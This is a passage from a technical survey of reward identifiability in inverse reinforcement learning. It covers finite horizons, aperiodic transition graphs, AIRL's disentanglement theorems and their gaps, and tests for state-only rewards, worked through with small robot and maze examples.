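The observed log-odds are 0.9 and 0.09, which give r(B) − r(C) = 1 and r(A) − r(B) = −1. Without a deadline, the observer has only one log-odds, 0.397, for working out both differences. With five decisions left, the agent behaves almost as if there were no deadline, so most of the extra evidence comes from the last few decisions of each run.

### The assumption that the reward stays the same

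We can describe a deadline by adding a clock to the state. States at different times are then never linked, as in the earlier example with the hours of the day. There is thus at least one linked class for each time step, even if the original environment is decomposable. If the reward may change over time, at least one number per time step stays unknown. For example, raising the reward of every state at the tenth step by 5 does not affect any choice.

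If the reward may also depend on the action, there are n unknown numbers at each step. Cao and colleagues show that Theorem 1 carries over, with any function v_t(s) for each time step, as long as v_T equals the terminal reward, which is the reward for the state the agent ends in. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe the same freedom as potential shaping with a separate potential for each time step and zero potential after the last one.

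The extra information thus comes from assuming that the reward does not change over time. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) explains that this assumption helps economists only when behavior changes over time, because time then changes the value of the future but not the current payoffs. In a common version of the argument, choices in the last period determine the payoffs, and choices in the second-to-last period then determine the discount factor.

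Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use a weaker assumption, that the reward changes rarely. Their algorithm finds a reward that fits the policy with the fewest changes. It works backward from the deadline and starts a new interval whenever no constant reward fits any longer. They tested it on a grid of 25 cells with 50 time steps and five changes in the reward. The algorithm found all five changes when given the exact policy or an estimate from 8 million runs, but with 200,000 runs it found only 1.1 changes on average. The observer needs this much data because they must estimate a separate policy for each time step.

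### What each decision rules out

Suppose the observer knows the terminal reward and the policy in every state at every time step. Let δ(s,a) be the difference between a candidate reward and the true one, and let w_t be the resulting difference in soft values at time t. The candidate fits a run of T decisions exactly when

δ(s,a) = w_t(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) w_{t+1}(s')

for every t from 0 to T − 1, with w_T = 0.

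At the last decision, this equation reduces to δ(s,a) = w_{T−1}(s), so the error δ cannot depend on the action. Apart from the known terminal reward, the agent then chooses as if its discount factor were zero, so its choices directly show how the rewards of different actions in the same state compare.

At the decision before that, δ(s) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) δ(s') must be the same for every action, so for γ > 0, δ is an undetectable value change. If K contains only constants, two decisions are enough to recover any reward up to a constant, even one that depends on the action. So if an observer can recover a state-only reward in an environment without a deadline, they can recover any reward in that environment with a deadline, provided they can watch runs from every state.

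When K contains more than the constants, a longer horizon can still rule out the other errors. In a deterministic environment, for every state s and every j up to T − 1, δ must have the same value at all states the agent can reach from s in exactly j steps. If the agent can reach every state from some s in exactly j steps, for some j in this range, δ is constant.

The reward cannot be recovered up to a single constant if the lengths of all cycles share a factor greater than one. In a strongly connected graph whose cycle lengths have greatest common factor d, the states form d groups that the agent visits in a fixed order. An error in the reward that is constant within each group does not affect any choice, so d constants, one per group, stay unknown however long the horizon is.

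### From whole runs to single rewards

Kim and colleagues study runs that begin in a given state and distinguish two levels of identification. At the trajectory level, the observer can recover the total reward of each run up to a constant shared by all runs from the same starting state. At the state-action level, the observer can recover each r(s,a) up to one constant shared by all state-action pairs.

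Their Theorem 1 states that trajectory-level identification is always possible if the transitions are deterministic and there is one starting state. With λ = 1, the probability of a run is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The log ratio of the probabilities of two runs therefore equals the difference between their totals. (Kim and colleagues do not discount the entropy bonus. If the bonus is discounted, the same argument works when we multiply the log-probability of the decision at time t by γ^t.)

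The observer must solve for the individual rewards from each run's total reward. Without discounting, each run gives an equation whose coefficients count how often each state-action pair occurs in the run. The observer can solve these equations if the matrix of counts has full rank, which requires sufficiently varied runs.

Kim and colleagues describe this variety with a domain graph, which has a vertex for each state-action pair. An arrow leads from (s,a) to (s',a') if action a can take the agent from s to s'. The graph is coverable if, for some number T₀, the agent can reach every vertex from some initial vertex in exactly T₀ steps.

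Theorem 2 concerns strongly connected domain graphs where trajectory-level identification is possible. If the graph is coverable in T₀ steps, the observer can recover every r(s,a) up to a constant from runs with at least 2T₀ transitions. If it is not coverable, no horizon is long enough. Kim and colleagues also prove that a strongly connected graph is coverable exactly when it is aperiodic. For example, an agent that can go around cycles of lengths 2 and 3 can use up any number of steps from two upward before heading for a particular vertex. In a strongly connected deterministic environment, the observer can therefore recover even action-dependent rewards at long enough horizons exactly when the graph is aperiodic.

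Their test uses an algorithm that Denardo published in 1977 to find the greatest common factor of all cycle lengths, in time proportional to the number of arrows. The ordinary transition graph has the same cycle lengths as the domain graph and fewer arrows, so we can run the test on it instead:

1. Choose a state and label every state with its distance from that state.
2. For each arrow from u to v, compute the label of u plus 1 minus the label of v.
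3. Find the greatest common factor of these numbers. The graph is aperiodic if it is 1.

In the three-state example, A has label 0, and B and C have label 1. The arrows A→B and A→C give 0, B→A gives 2, and C→B gives 1. The greatest common factor of these values is 1, so the graph is aperiodic and the reward is recoverable if the deadline is long enough.

For graphs that are not strongly connected, being coverable is still sufficient but no longer necessary. Kim and colleagues test whether a graph is coverable by checking which entries of a high power of the transition matrix are positive.

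### Visit counts and random transitions

Cao and colleagues extend these results to random transitions and to any known terminal reward. An environment has full access at horizon T if the agent can be in any state when it makes its last decision. They state in Theorem 3 that recovering the reward from runs of length T requires full access at some horizon of at least T.

Their second condition, full action-rank, uses a matrix with one row for each sequence of actions. Each row lists the expected number of visits to each state from the given start, with a visit at time t weighted by γ^t. The environment has full action-rank if the matrix's rank equals the number of states. By Theorem 4, full access and full action-rank at the same horizon are sufficient to recover a reward r(s,a) up to a constant. Full access lets the observer see the last decision in every state, which shows how the rewards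 of different actions there compare. This leaves one unknown number for each state, which the visit counts determine.

For the three-state example, Cao and colleagues use a horizon of seven and no discounting. They list four paths from A.

| Path | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C B A C B A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A B A C B A B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A B A C B A C | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A B A B A B A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

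The first and third rows are the same, but the other rows are linearly independent of them and of each other, so the rank is 3. The horizon of seven comes from a general bound for deterministic environments. If the start lies on two cycles whose lengths R and R' have no common factor, and the agent can reach every state within d transitions, then any horizon of at least d + RR' is enough. Here the bound is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. Kim and colleagues' bound of 2T₀ transitions would require 11 decisions.

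Five decisions are enough. The paths ABABA, ABACB and ACBAC have visit counts (3, 2, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2), which are linearly independent. With four decisions and no discounting, the paths ABAC and ACBA have the same counts, and the rank is only 2. Discounting distinguishes these two paths because they visit the states in a different order, so four decisions are enough in theory. But if γ is close to 1, the difference is small and hard to measure.

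With random transitions, Cao and colleagues' Corollary 2 gives the same horizon bounds if the number of linearly independent outcome distributions at every state equals the number of possible successors. Theorem 4 also includes a converse, that the reward is ambiguous in any environment with full access but without full action-rank. This converse is false for some environments with random transitions.

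Suppose the robot starts in a hall, where the red and green buttons each lead to room X or room Y with probability 1/2. In either room, red keeps the robot where it is and green moves it to the other room. The blue button leads to the hall from anywhere. If we fix the sequence of buttons in advance, the robot is always as likely to be in X as in Y, so the columns for X and Y are identical and the rank is at most 2 at every horizon. But once the robot is in X, it can choose among all three places. With a horizon of three, we can compare the places' rewards from its second decision and the rewards of different buttons from its last. The converse holds if the matrix also has rows for plans that choose a button by a rule based on the current state. Cao and colleagues mention in a footnote that one can treat such a rule as a single action.

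*Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact test for any finite horizon, including for environments with random transitions. As we did for δ, they write one equation for each time, each state the agent can occupy at that time, and each action. They then check whether constants are the only reward errors that satisfy every equation. The test takes polynomial time, whereas the number of rows in Cao and colleagues' matrix grows exponentially with the horizon.

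Shehab and colleagues apply the test to a grid of 25 cells with a horizon of 15. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moves to a random neighboring cell or stays where it is. The reward can be recovered up to a constant, whichever cell the agent starts in. The test fails if the agent can never stay in a cell, because every move then takes it to a cell of the opposite color, as on a checkerboard. The test also fails on two grids with one-way barriers, where the rewards that can't be recovered belong to cells in or along the barriers. For one of these grids, the researchers also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the distances to two landmarks. The observer can then recover the reward exactly in three of four layouts and up to a constant in the fourth.

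### The terminal reward

These results require the observer to know the terminal reward. If the observer's terminal reward is too high by w(s), then by potential shaping, a reward that is too high by w(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) w(s') explains the behavior equally well. If the terminal reward is unknown, w can be any function of the state, and all n unknown numbers from Theorem 1 are again undetermined.

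If the terminal reward equals the soft value V of the problem without a deadline, the deadline has no effect on behavior, and the agent follows the same policy at every step.

An observer who sees only the early part of each run faces the same problem, because the soft value at the last observed step acts as an unknown terminal reward. Economists call such data a short panel, and data that include the final period a long panel. Abbring and Daljord's result for finite horizons generally needs a long panel.

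### Comparing the two conditions

In a strongly connected deterministic environment, decomposability implies aperiodicity. If the graph were periodic, the states would form two or more groups that the agent visits in a fixed order. All successors of a state would then be in the same group, so no link could connect different groups.

The converse is false, as the three-state example shows. A one-way ring of n rooms where the robot can wait only in room 1 is a stronger counterexample. It has cycles of lengths 1 and n, so it is aperiodic. But only room 1 has two successors, itself and room 2, so the linked classes are {1, 2} and each other room by itself. Without a deadline, n − 1 numbers stay unknown.

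With a deadline of n decisions and a start in room 1, the observer can compare the reward of room 1 with that of every other room. If the robot waits one extra step in room 1 before leaving, it does not reach the last room it would otherwise have visited. Without discounting, the log ratio of the probabilities of the two runs is the difference between the rewards of room 1 and that last room. The observer can make this comparison for each of the other rooms by using runs with different waiting times.

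The following table gives the number of unknowns in a state-only reward without a deadline, and in any reward with a known, sufficiently distant deadline. The counts hold when transitions are deterministic and runs start from every state.

| Environment | Greatest common factor of cycle lengths | Unknowns without a deadline | Unknowns with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, every button switches rooms | 2 | 2 | 2 |
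| Grid where every move changes color | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A→B or C, B→A, C→B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One-way ring of n rooms, waiting possible in one | 1 | n − 1 | 1 |
| Connected maze with two-way corridors, waiting possible in one place | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two conditions coincide in a connected graph where the agent can reverse every move. Going to a neighboring state and back is a cycle of length 2, so such a graph is aperiodic exactly when it has a cycle of odd length. Waiting in a state, where the agent can do so, is a cycle of length 1. Adding a detour around an odd cycle changes whether a route has an odd or even number of steps, so any two states have a route with an even number of steps between them. Because moves are reversible, states two steps apart on this route are both successors of the state between them, so all states are linked.

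Kim and colleagues expect physical environments to be aperiodic because an object at rest stays at rest if the agent applies no force. The point mass from the earlier section has such resting states, but without a deadline the observer cannot distinguish a reward of v for velocity from a reward of 0.20p for position. With a deadline, it can. When two decisions are left, force still changes the last rewarded velocity, but it changes the position only after the last reward. A robot with the velocity reward therefore prefers to push forward, while one with the position reward has no preference. Even with 100 decisions left, a unit of forward force adds about 2.4 times as much to the discounted total under the velocity reward as under the position reward, when γ = 0.99 and dt = 0.05.

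Kim and colleagues also advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values from its behavior in a maze to give the mouse a place where it can stay still, since one such state guarantees identification. Their theorem supports this advice for deterministic, strongly connected mazes if each trial ends after a known number of moves, the mouse plans for that ending, and the neuroscientist records the trial to the end. The neuroscientist must also know the value of the final state, which is doubtful if the mouse expects food or rest afterward.

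If the mouse behaves as if the trial had no end, one resting place is enough only if the reward is state-only and the layout links all the places in the maze. Two-way corridors ensure the linking. With one-way doors, the maze may resemble the ring, where one resting place leaves n − 1 numbers unknown. The neuroscientist could then let the mouse rest everywhere, or add corridors until the union-find test finds a single linked class.

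## The disentanglement argument in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The observer in the previous sections knows the demonstrator's policy and the transition kernel, and solves equations for the reward. This is impractical for a robot with continuous states and unknown dynamics. Fu and colleagues therefore proposed AIRL, which learns the reward by trial and error. They introduced the decomposability condition to explain when its rewards can be reused in other environments. We again assume that runs have no deadline, and set λ = 1 throughout.

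### The discriminator and the policy

AIRL adapts an idea from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces artificial samples and a classifier, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a given sample is real. In AIRL, the generator is a policy π, the samples are the steps it takes, and the real data are the demonstrator's steps. The discriminator has a special form:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)).

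Only the function f is learned, because the algorithm knows the probabilities of its own policy. Training repeats three steps.

1. Run the current policy and record its steps.
2. Adjust f by logistic regression, so that D is high on the demonstrator's steps and low on the policy's.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with log D − log(1 − D) as the reward.

Substituting the formula for D shows that the reward in step 3 equals f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The average of −log π(a|s) over actions is the entropy of the policy, so this step trains a soft-optimal agent whose reward is f.

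The best possible classifier gives each step the probability ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), where ρ_E and ρ_π are the frequencies of that step in the demonstrator's and the policy's runs. Let π_E be the demonstrator's policy, and let d_E(s) and d_π(s) be the shares of time that the demonstrator and the policy spend in state s. Solving for f gives

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(d_E(s)/d_π(s)).

Once the policy matches the demonstrator, the last term is zero, D is 1/2 everywhere, and f equals log π_E. By the policy equation, log π_E(a|s) is Q(s,a) − V(s), the soft advantage of the action.

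Kang stresses that the soft advantage contains no information beyond the demonstrator's action probabilities. AIRL provides a way to estimate it with neural networks when there are too many states to count actions in each one.

### Why the advantage is a poor reward

Setting v = 0 in Theorem 1 gives the false reward log π_E. An agent with this reward has a soft value of zero in every state, so it behaves the same whether or not it looks ahead. Cao and colleagues make the related observation that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly treat the demonstrator as myopic.

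For the robot in the running example, this reward is assigned to button presses, so it rewards the wrong ones once someone rewires the buttons. Fu and colleagues call the advantage a heavily entangled reward, because it scores each action by what was best under the old transitions.

### Splitting the advantage into reward and value

To separate the reward from the transitions, Fu and colleagues let f depend on the next state and restrict its form:

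f(s,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

This is the reward g with potential shaping by h, so step 3 trains the same policy as it would with g alone. But the discriminator still needs h. Gleave and Toyer explain that the advantage differs between actions in the same state, so no function of the current state can represent it.

In Theorem C.1 of Fu and colleagues, the environment is deterministic and decomposable, and the true reward r depends only on the state. If f reaches its optimum, then g equals r and h equals the soft value V, each up to a constant. The following proof is essentially Gleave and Toyer's.

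With a state-only reward and a single next state s' for each action, the soft advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). At the optimum, f equals it on every possible transition:

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

We collect the terms that depend on s on the left:

[g(s) − h(s)] − [r(s) − V(s)] = γ[V(s') − h(s')].

The left side is the same for every successor of s, so V − h must be too. It therefore has equal values at linked states, and in a decomposable environment all states are linked. Hence h(s) = V(s) + c for some number c, and substituting this into the equation gives g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c. Kang states the result with these linked constants. (Gleave and Toyer's proof has a reversed sign, which affects only the constants.)

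The lemma that Fu and colleagues use assumes that the equation holds for all pairs of states s and s'. If that were true, the proof would not need links. Gleave and Toyer's more careful version assumes the equation only for transitions that can occur, and uses the links to prove the result.

For the robot, g is therefore 1 higher in room B than in room A, as is the true reward. The four values of f on the old transitions are still the log-probabilities of the buttons, but f now depends on the pair of rooms in each transition, so g remains correct after the rewiring.

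### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues define a learned reward r' as disentangled, with respect to the true reward r and a set of transition kernels, if r' and r give the same optimal policy under every kernel in the set. If the set contains only the training environment, every reward that fits the demonstrations is disentangled. On the checkerboard grid, the false rewards are disentangled with respect to the set of all environments where every move changes color, but not if the set also includes one where the robot can stay in place.

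Theorem 5.1 is about the largest possible set. With the premise that its statement omits, the argument is as follows.

1. The true reward depends only on the state.
2. The learned reward depends only on the state.
3. In the training environment, the learned reward gives exactly the demonstrator's soft-optimal policy.
4. The training environment is decomposable.
5. The training environment is deterministic.

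Conclusion: the learned reward equals the true one up to a constant, and is therefore disentangled with respect to all transition kernels.

The first three premises imply that the two rewards differ by a shaping term that does not depend on the action. The last two make the potential in that term constant, so the rewards differ by a constant. Without the fifth premise, the proof has the gap described in the section on random transitions. But only the training environment has to be deterministic. Rewards that differ by a constant also give the same policy in new environments with random transitions, as long as the agent cannot end the run.

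None of these premises involves a discriminator, so the theorem applies to any method that finds a state-only reward that yields the right policy. *f-IRL* restates the theorem for an algorithm that matches the distribution of visited states. Theorem C.1 is specific to AIRL. It assumes an optimal f and also identifies h as the soft value.

### Must a disentangled reward be state-only?

In the other direction, Theorem 5.2 states that a reward disentangled with respect to all transition kernels must be state-only. Fu and colleagues support it with the three-state loop described earlier, where the agent goes from S to A or B and back, and the true reward is 1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S. They consider an ordinary maximizer without discounting.

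Their alternative reward gives the agent 1 for action a in S, −1 for action b in S, and nothing in A or B. This is the true reward shaped with potentials of 0 in S, 1 in A and −1 in B, so the agent still chooses a. If the two actions swap effects, choosing a takes the agent to B.

A short argument shows that every action-dependent reward fails, at least for soft-optimal agents. In an environment where all the actions in a given state lead to the same next state, an agent with a state-only reward takes them with equal probability. An agent with the reward r'(s,a) does so only if r' is the same for all of them. If it does so in every state, r' is therefore state-only.

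The theorem as written also covers rewards r'(s,a,s') that depend on the next state, and it is false for them. Gleave and Toyer prove that adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a reward leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged under all transition kernels, as long as s' is the state the agent actually reaches. A true reward r(s) plus this term is therefore disentangled but not state-only. AIRL's f(s,s') is an example when g has been recovered correctly. The shaped reward in the three-state loop is not disentangled because its shaping term for each action uses the state that action led to under the old dynamics.

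Theorem 5.2 also assumes that the true reward is state-only. Fu and colleagues state this assumption in their appendix, but not in the theorem. Without it the theorem would be false, since an action-dependent true reward is disentangled with respect to itself but is not state-only. In fact, the environment where actions don't affect transitions shows that a disentangled reward must then depend on actions. An agent with an action-dependent reward still prefers some actions there, and no state-only reward can reproduce that preference.

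### When training stops short of the optimum

Theorem C.1 assumes that f has reached its optimum. Gleave and Toyer note that AIRL has no general guarantee of getting there, and that f need not be the soft advantage of any reward during training. The formula for the best classifier shows what g contains in the meantime. If the discriminator is optimal but the policy does not yet match the demonstrator, the proof of Theorem C.1 gives

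g(s) = r(s) + log(d_E(s)/d_π(s)) + constant.

The learned reward is thus too high in states the policy visits less often than the demonstrator does, and too low in states it visits more often.

Suppose the robot's policy starts out random, and each round finds the best discriminator and then the soft-optimal policy for the new g. B's true reward is 1 higher than A's, and the demonstrator spends 71 percent of its time in B.

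| Round | Policy's share of time in B | Learned g(B) − g(A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.90 |
| 2 | 85% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 54% | 1.73 |
| 4 | 83% | 0.34 |

Each round multiplies the error by −γ, so the error changes sign and shrinks by only 10 percent. An observer who stopped after the second round would conclude that the robot's reward barely depends on which room it is in. In this example, the error falls by 95 percent per round if the policy updates are smaller, with each moving the log-odds only halfway to the new optimum.

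The theorem describes the optimum, so the objection does not refute it, but the observer has to check whether training reached that optimum. A discriminator that can still tell the two sets of steps apart is a clear sign that it did not. Failure to tell them apart is weaker evidence of success, since Kang points out that the discriminator must also be flexible enough to represent the best classifier. To guard against rewards that fit only the latest policy, Fu and colleagues also train the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations.

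### States and transitions missing from the data

The equation in the proof holds only for transitions on which f has reached its optimum, so the recorded transitions have to link all the states. Kang notes that h is unconstrained at states that no recorded transition enters, and g is unconstrained at states that none leaves. For example, if the recording stops whenever the robot reaches its goal, no recorded transition starts there, so the goal's reward remains unknown.

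If every state can reach every other, an infinite record of a soft-optimal demonstrator contains every transition, but a finite record may miss some. If one action's Q value is 12 higher than the other's, the demonstrator takes the worse action about once in 160,000 choices. When that action provides the only link between two groups of states, a data set of ordinary size will probably miss it, which leaves a separate unknown constant for each group.

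The ends of runs cause another difficulty. Gleave and Toyer explain that AIRL's discriminator loss sums over the steps of a run without discounting, so each run must eventually enter an absorbing state for the sum to be finite. The training data leave out the time spent in that state, so AIRL cannot learn its reward. Many implementations implicitly set it to zero. The constant in g then matters, as it did for the robot with a third button that ends the run.

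Such a constant can also make a learned reward look better than it is. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding by Kostrikov and others that a fixed positive reward for every step is enough to produce seemingly competent behavior in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends when it falls. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on runs of fixed length, where the agent cannot affect how many rewards it collects.

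### Random transitions and the form of f

If transitions are random, the state-only reward may not be recoverable even from a perfectly known policy. AIRL has an additional problem because, as Gleave and Toyer observe, two actions with different advantages can lead to the same next state. Since f(s,s') has only one value for that transition, it cannot equal both advantages.

The robot with slippery wheels shows how large the effect can be. It reaches the left room with probability 0.8 if it presses red and 0.3 if it presses green. Suppose the reward is 1 higher in the left room and γ is 0.9. The robot then presses red with probability 0.611, so the advantages of red and green are −0.493 and −0.943. When the robot arrives in the left room, f would have to equal −0.493 if it had pressed red and −0.943 if it had pressed green.

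The best discriminator of the restricted form is a compromise between these values. Even if the policy already matches the demonstrator exactly, minimizing the loss gives g(left) − g(right) ≈ 0.25 instead of 1. A policy retrained on this g would press red with probability 0.528, so training would also move the policy away from the demonstrator's. Yet this environment satisfies Cao and colleagues' condition for random transitions, and an observer who solved the equations directly would recover the reward up to a constant.

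Fu and colleagues suggest that in random environments we can view f as an estimate of the advantage from a single sample of the next state. This would be enough if the average of f over next states equaled the advantage, but the example shows that the discriminator's loss does not enforce this. Kang discusses a repair from 2024 that replaces h(s') with its expected value under a learned model of the transitions. The score can then equal the advantage, apart from errors in the model. This leaves the original question of whether the environment has undetectable value changes other than constants. *IRL Identification Boundaries*, part of the documentation for the econirl software package, also separates these two problems.

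### Discounting

Fu and colleagues justify AIRL as a form of maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which chooses the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely under a soft-optimal policy. For simplicity, they derive the connection without discounting. Gleave and Toyer prove a version of it for deterministic environments, also without discounting. They show that when f is already the soft advantage of some reward and the policy is optimal for that reward, adjusting the discriminator changes the reward in the same direction as maximizing the likelihood would. They note that people still routinely use AIRL with discounting.

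This weakens the explanation of why training should move toward the optimum, but Theorem C.1 does not rely on that explanation. When the learned policy matches π_E, the best classifier gives f = log π_E for any discount factor. The policy step then cannot improve the policy, because π_E is already soft-optimal for the reward log π_E under any discount factor.

The discount factor does matter inside f. Suppose the demonstrator discounts by γ but the observer uses another value γ̂ in the formula for f. Repeating the proof gives h = (γ/γ̂)V and

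g(s) = r(s) + (γ/γ̂ − 1)V(s),

each up to a constant. The learned reward now includes a share of the old soft value, which depends on the old transitions. It is therefore entangled in general, although f fits perfectly.

### Does a soft actor-critic policy step prevent disentanglement?

AIRL can use any reinforcement learning algorithm to improve its policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus with weight α, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat proximal policy optimization (PPO) as maximizing reward alone. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they argue that AIRL with SAC cannot produce a disentangled reward. Their Theorem 1 states that the learned reward is

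r'(s) = r(s) + γE[d(s')] − d(s) + γα E[log π(a'|s')],

where d is a function of the state and a' is the next action. The last term depends on the policy, and so on the old environment.

This term arises because only the learner has the entropy bonus. The theorem also assumes that the learner and the demonstrator have the same policy, and these assumptions are almost incompatible. A demonstrator without the bonus takes only actions with the highest Q value, while a learner with the bonus takes every action with positive probability. Their policies can coincide only if all k actions are equally good in every state. The learner then takes each action with probability 1/k, so the extra term is the constant −γα log k and doesn't entangle the reward with the dynamics.

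Zhang and colleagues also say that Theorem 5.1 of Fu and colleagues rests on the standard Bellman equation, but the theorem's proof uses the soft Bellman equation. If the demonstrator's entropy bonus has weight λ and the learner's has weight α, multiplying the true reward by α/λ gives the learner exactly the demonstrator's policy. The difference in weights then changes the scale of the reward but does not add a term that depends on the transitions.

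However, SAC can distort the reward in another way. As Zhang and colleagues describe their algorithm, SAC receives log D − log(1 − D) as its reward. This equals f − log π, which already includes an entropy bonus of weight 1. SAC adds its own bonus of weight α, for a total weight of 1 + α. PPO with the same reward has only the bonus in the reward, so it is the kind of soft learner that AIRL's theory requires.

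With the double bonus, a policy that matches the demonstrator is no longer stable, because it is not random enough to be optimal for f = log π_E. In the two-room example with α = 1, the discriminator and the policy balance when the policy spends 64 percent of its time in B instead of 71 percent, and the learned reward difference is then 1.31 instead of 1. The error is again log(d_E(s)/d_π(s)), which depends on how often each agent visits each state in the training environment. Giving SAC the reward f alone and setting α to 1 would remove the error.

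## When the true reward depends on actions

The results so far assume that the demonstrator's reward depends only on its state. Many agents' rewards also depend on their actions, as when a robot uses energy to move or a firm pays to enter a market. econirl's *Identification Boundary* lists entry and exit, product choice and capital investment among the settings where payoffs differ by action. The observed policy can refute the state-only assumption but not confirm it.

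### A test of the premise

Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues states that a state-only reward fits an observed policy if and only if some function v satisfies

λ Δlog π(a) = γ ΔT(a) v, for every action a.

The observer solved these same equations earlier for the soft values, and any solution gives a state-only reward through the formula for r_v.

A solution may not exist, because there are n(k − 1) equations in only n unknowns. The rank of the system is n minus the dimension of K, so the policy must satisfy n(k − 2) + dim K independent restrictions for a solution to exist. There is always at least one restriction, since k is at least 2 and K contains the constants. The grid of 100 squares and four directions has 201. If both buttons always switch rooms, there are two restrictions: the robot must press each button with probability 1/2 in each room. Observing any other policy would refute the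 premise, even though this environment provides no information about a state-only reward.

With two rooms and the actions "stay" and "move", the equations are

λ log[π(stay|A)/π(move|A)] = γ [v(A) − v(B)]

λ log[π(stay|B)/π(move|B)] = γ [v(B) − v(A)].

The right-hand sides add up to zero, so the log-odds on the left must too. This happens exactly when π(stay|A) = π(move|B), so the robot must head for room A with the same probability from either room.

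The restriction contains neither γ nor λ, because changing them only rescales v. The observer can therefore run the test without knowing the discount factor γ, but cannot use the state-only premise to estimate it, because a policy that passes the test for one positive γ passes for every positive γ.

Suppose that the robot earns 1 in room B and 0 in room A, but loses 0.5 whenever it presses "move". With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, it stays in A with probability 0.348 and leaves B with probability 0.164. The two log-odds of staying add up to 1, the sum of the penalties for moving in each direction. No state-only reward fits, because it would make the log-odds add up to 0. With about 50 choices in each room, the observed sum is twice its standard error. If the penalty is only 0.05, the observer needs about 3,900 choices in each room. The observer cannot tell from a nonzero sum which assumption is wrong,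 since the reward may depend on actions, the robot may not be soft-optimal, or the observer may have the wrong transition kernel.

### Rewards that pass the test anyway

If a policy passes, some state-only reward produces it. By Theorem 1, the true reward differs from this state-only reward by expected shaping, but it may depend on the action.

The first false reward, obtained from v = 0, is an example. A robot that really had this reward would be rewarded for the buttons it presses, not the rooms it reaches. It would still behave like a robot that earns 1 in room B, so it would pass the test. An observer who assumes a state-only reward would then wrongly expect the robot to keep heading for B after someone rewires the buttons.

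In the two rooms, the test depends only on the sum of the two penalties for moving. A penalty of 0.5 for leaving A and a bonus of 0.5 for leaving B cancel out, so the reward passes. Such cancellation is unlikely if the rewards for different actions are unrelated, but some natural rewards, such as the arrival rewards described earlier, always pass.

*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* makes the same point about restrictions on payoffs in economics. Data can reject some false restrictions, but others fit perfectly, so the analyst needs grounds other than fit to justify a restriction. For the robot, those grounds could come from knowledge of its design or from a second environment where the competing rewards predict different behavior.

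### When no state-only reward fits

When the equations have no exact solution, Cao and colleagues suggest, in a remark, using the least-squares solution. Theorem 1 turns the resulting function v into a reward that fits the policy exactly but depends on the action. The residual for each action is the difference between the reward for that action and the reward for the reference action. The least-squares solution minimizes the sum of the squares of these differences, and in that sense makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible. With three or more actions, the result generally changes with the choice of reference action. Measuring each action's reward against the average for its state would avoid this.

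For the robot that receives a penalty of 0.5 for moving, the method recovers the true reward up to a constant, because the penalty is the same in both directions and no difference in soft values could produce that pattern. If the penalty is 1 for moving from A and 0 for moving from B, the method returns a penalty of 0.5 in each direction.

The same preferences can also give different rewards in different environments, even with unlimited data. Suppose again that "move" has a penalty of 0.5 in both rooms, but that in room B each button has its intended effect only 75 percent of the time. In the least-squares reward, the penalty for moving is then 0.3 in A and 0.6 in B. The method attributes as much of the action-dependence to soft values as they could produce, and that amount depends on the transition kernel.

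An observer who considers only state-only rewards will infer an incorrect policy. In the original two rooms, every state-only reward makes the robot head for B with equal probability from both rooms. The maximum-likelihood state-only reward sets this probability to 0.799 and makes B's reward 1.53 higher than A's, although the true difference is 1. The robot is usually in B, so its reluctance to press "move" looks like a stronger preference for B.

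Adversarial training has the same limit. In an econirl test case with action-dependent rewards, state-only AIRL failed all eight numerical checks. Its policy had a total variation distance of 0.40 from the correct one, where 0 means identical action probabilities and 1 means no overlap. Fu and colleagues' state-only AIRL also imitates less well than their action-dependent version on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A state-only reward cannot match any policy that fails the test in Theorem 5, however long the training. econirl's claim that this holds for all agents with action-dependent payoffs is too strong, because arrival rewards are an exception.

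### The premise depends on the description of the state

Whether a reward is state-only depends on what the state records. Suppose the environment is deterministic and a designer adds the agent's previous state and action to the state description. This pair determines the current state, so the enlarged environment has nk states, one for each pair (s,a). Any reward r(s,a) can now be expressed as a state-only reward, because the agent can receive r(s,a)/γ in the enlarged state (s,a), one step after it acts.

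However, the observer gains nothing. When the agent is in the original state s, its next enlarged state is one of the k pairs (s,a). These pairs are linked to one another, but not to a pair that begins with a different state. If every original state has a predecessor, there is thus one linked class per original state, or n in all. The formula for undetectable reward changes becomes, apart from the factor 1/γ,

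δ(s,a) = c(s) − γ c(τ(s,a)),

where c can be any function of the original state. This is potential shaping in the original environment, so the observer again faces the n unknown numbers of Theorem 1.

The test also can no longer rule out any policy. In the enlarged environment, it requires only that the agent's choices in s do not depend on how it reached s, which is true of every policy in the original environment. With random transitions, the enlarged state must also include the outcome of the last action. This adds more unknowns, because only the average reward over the possible outcomes affects behavior.

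A smaller addition to the state can also be useful. Suppose three rooms all have doors to one another, and the robot can stay or go through either door. The state records the current room and whether the robot has just moved. From room A, the next state is "A, stayed", "B, moved" or "C, moved". The sets of possible next states from rooms B and C overlap with this set and with each other, so all six states form one linked class. The observer can therefore recover both the room rewards and the penalties for moving, up to one constant.

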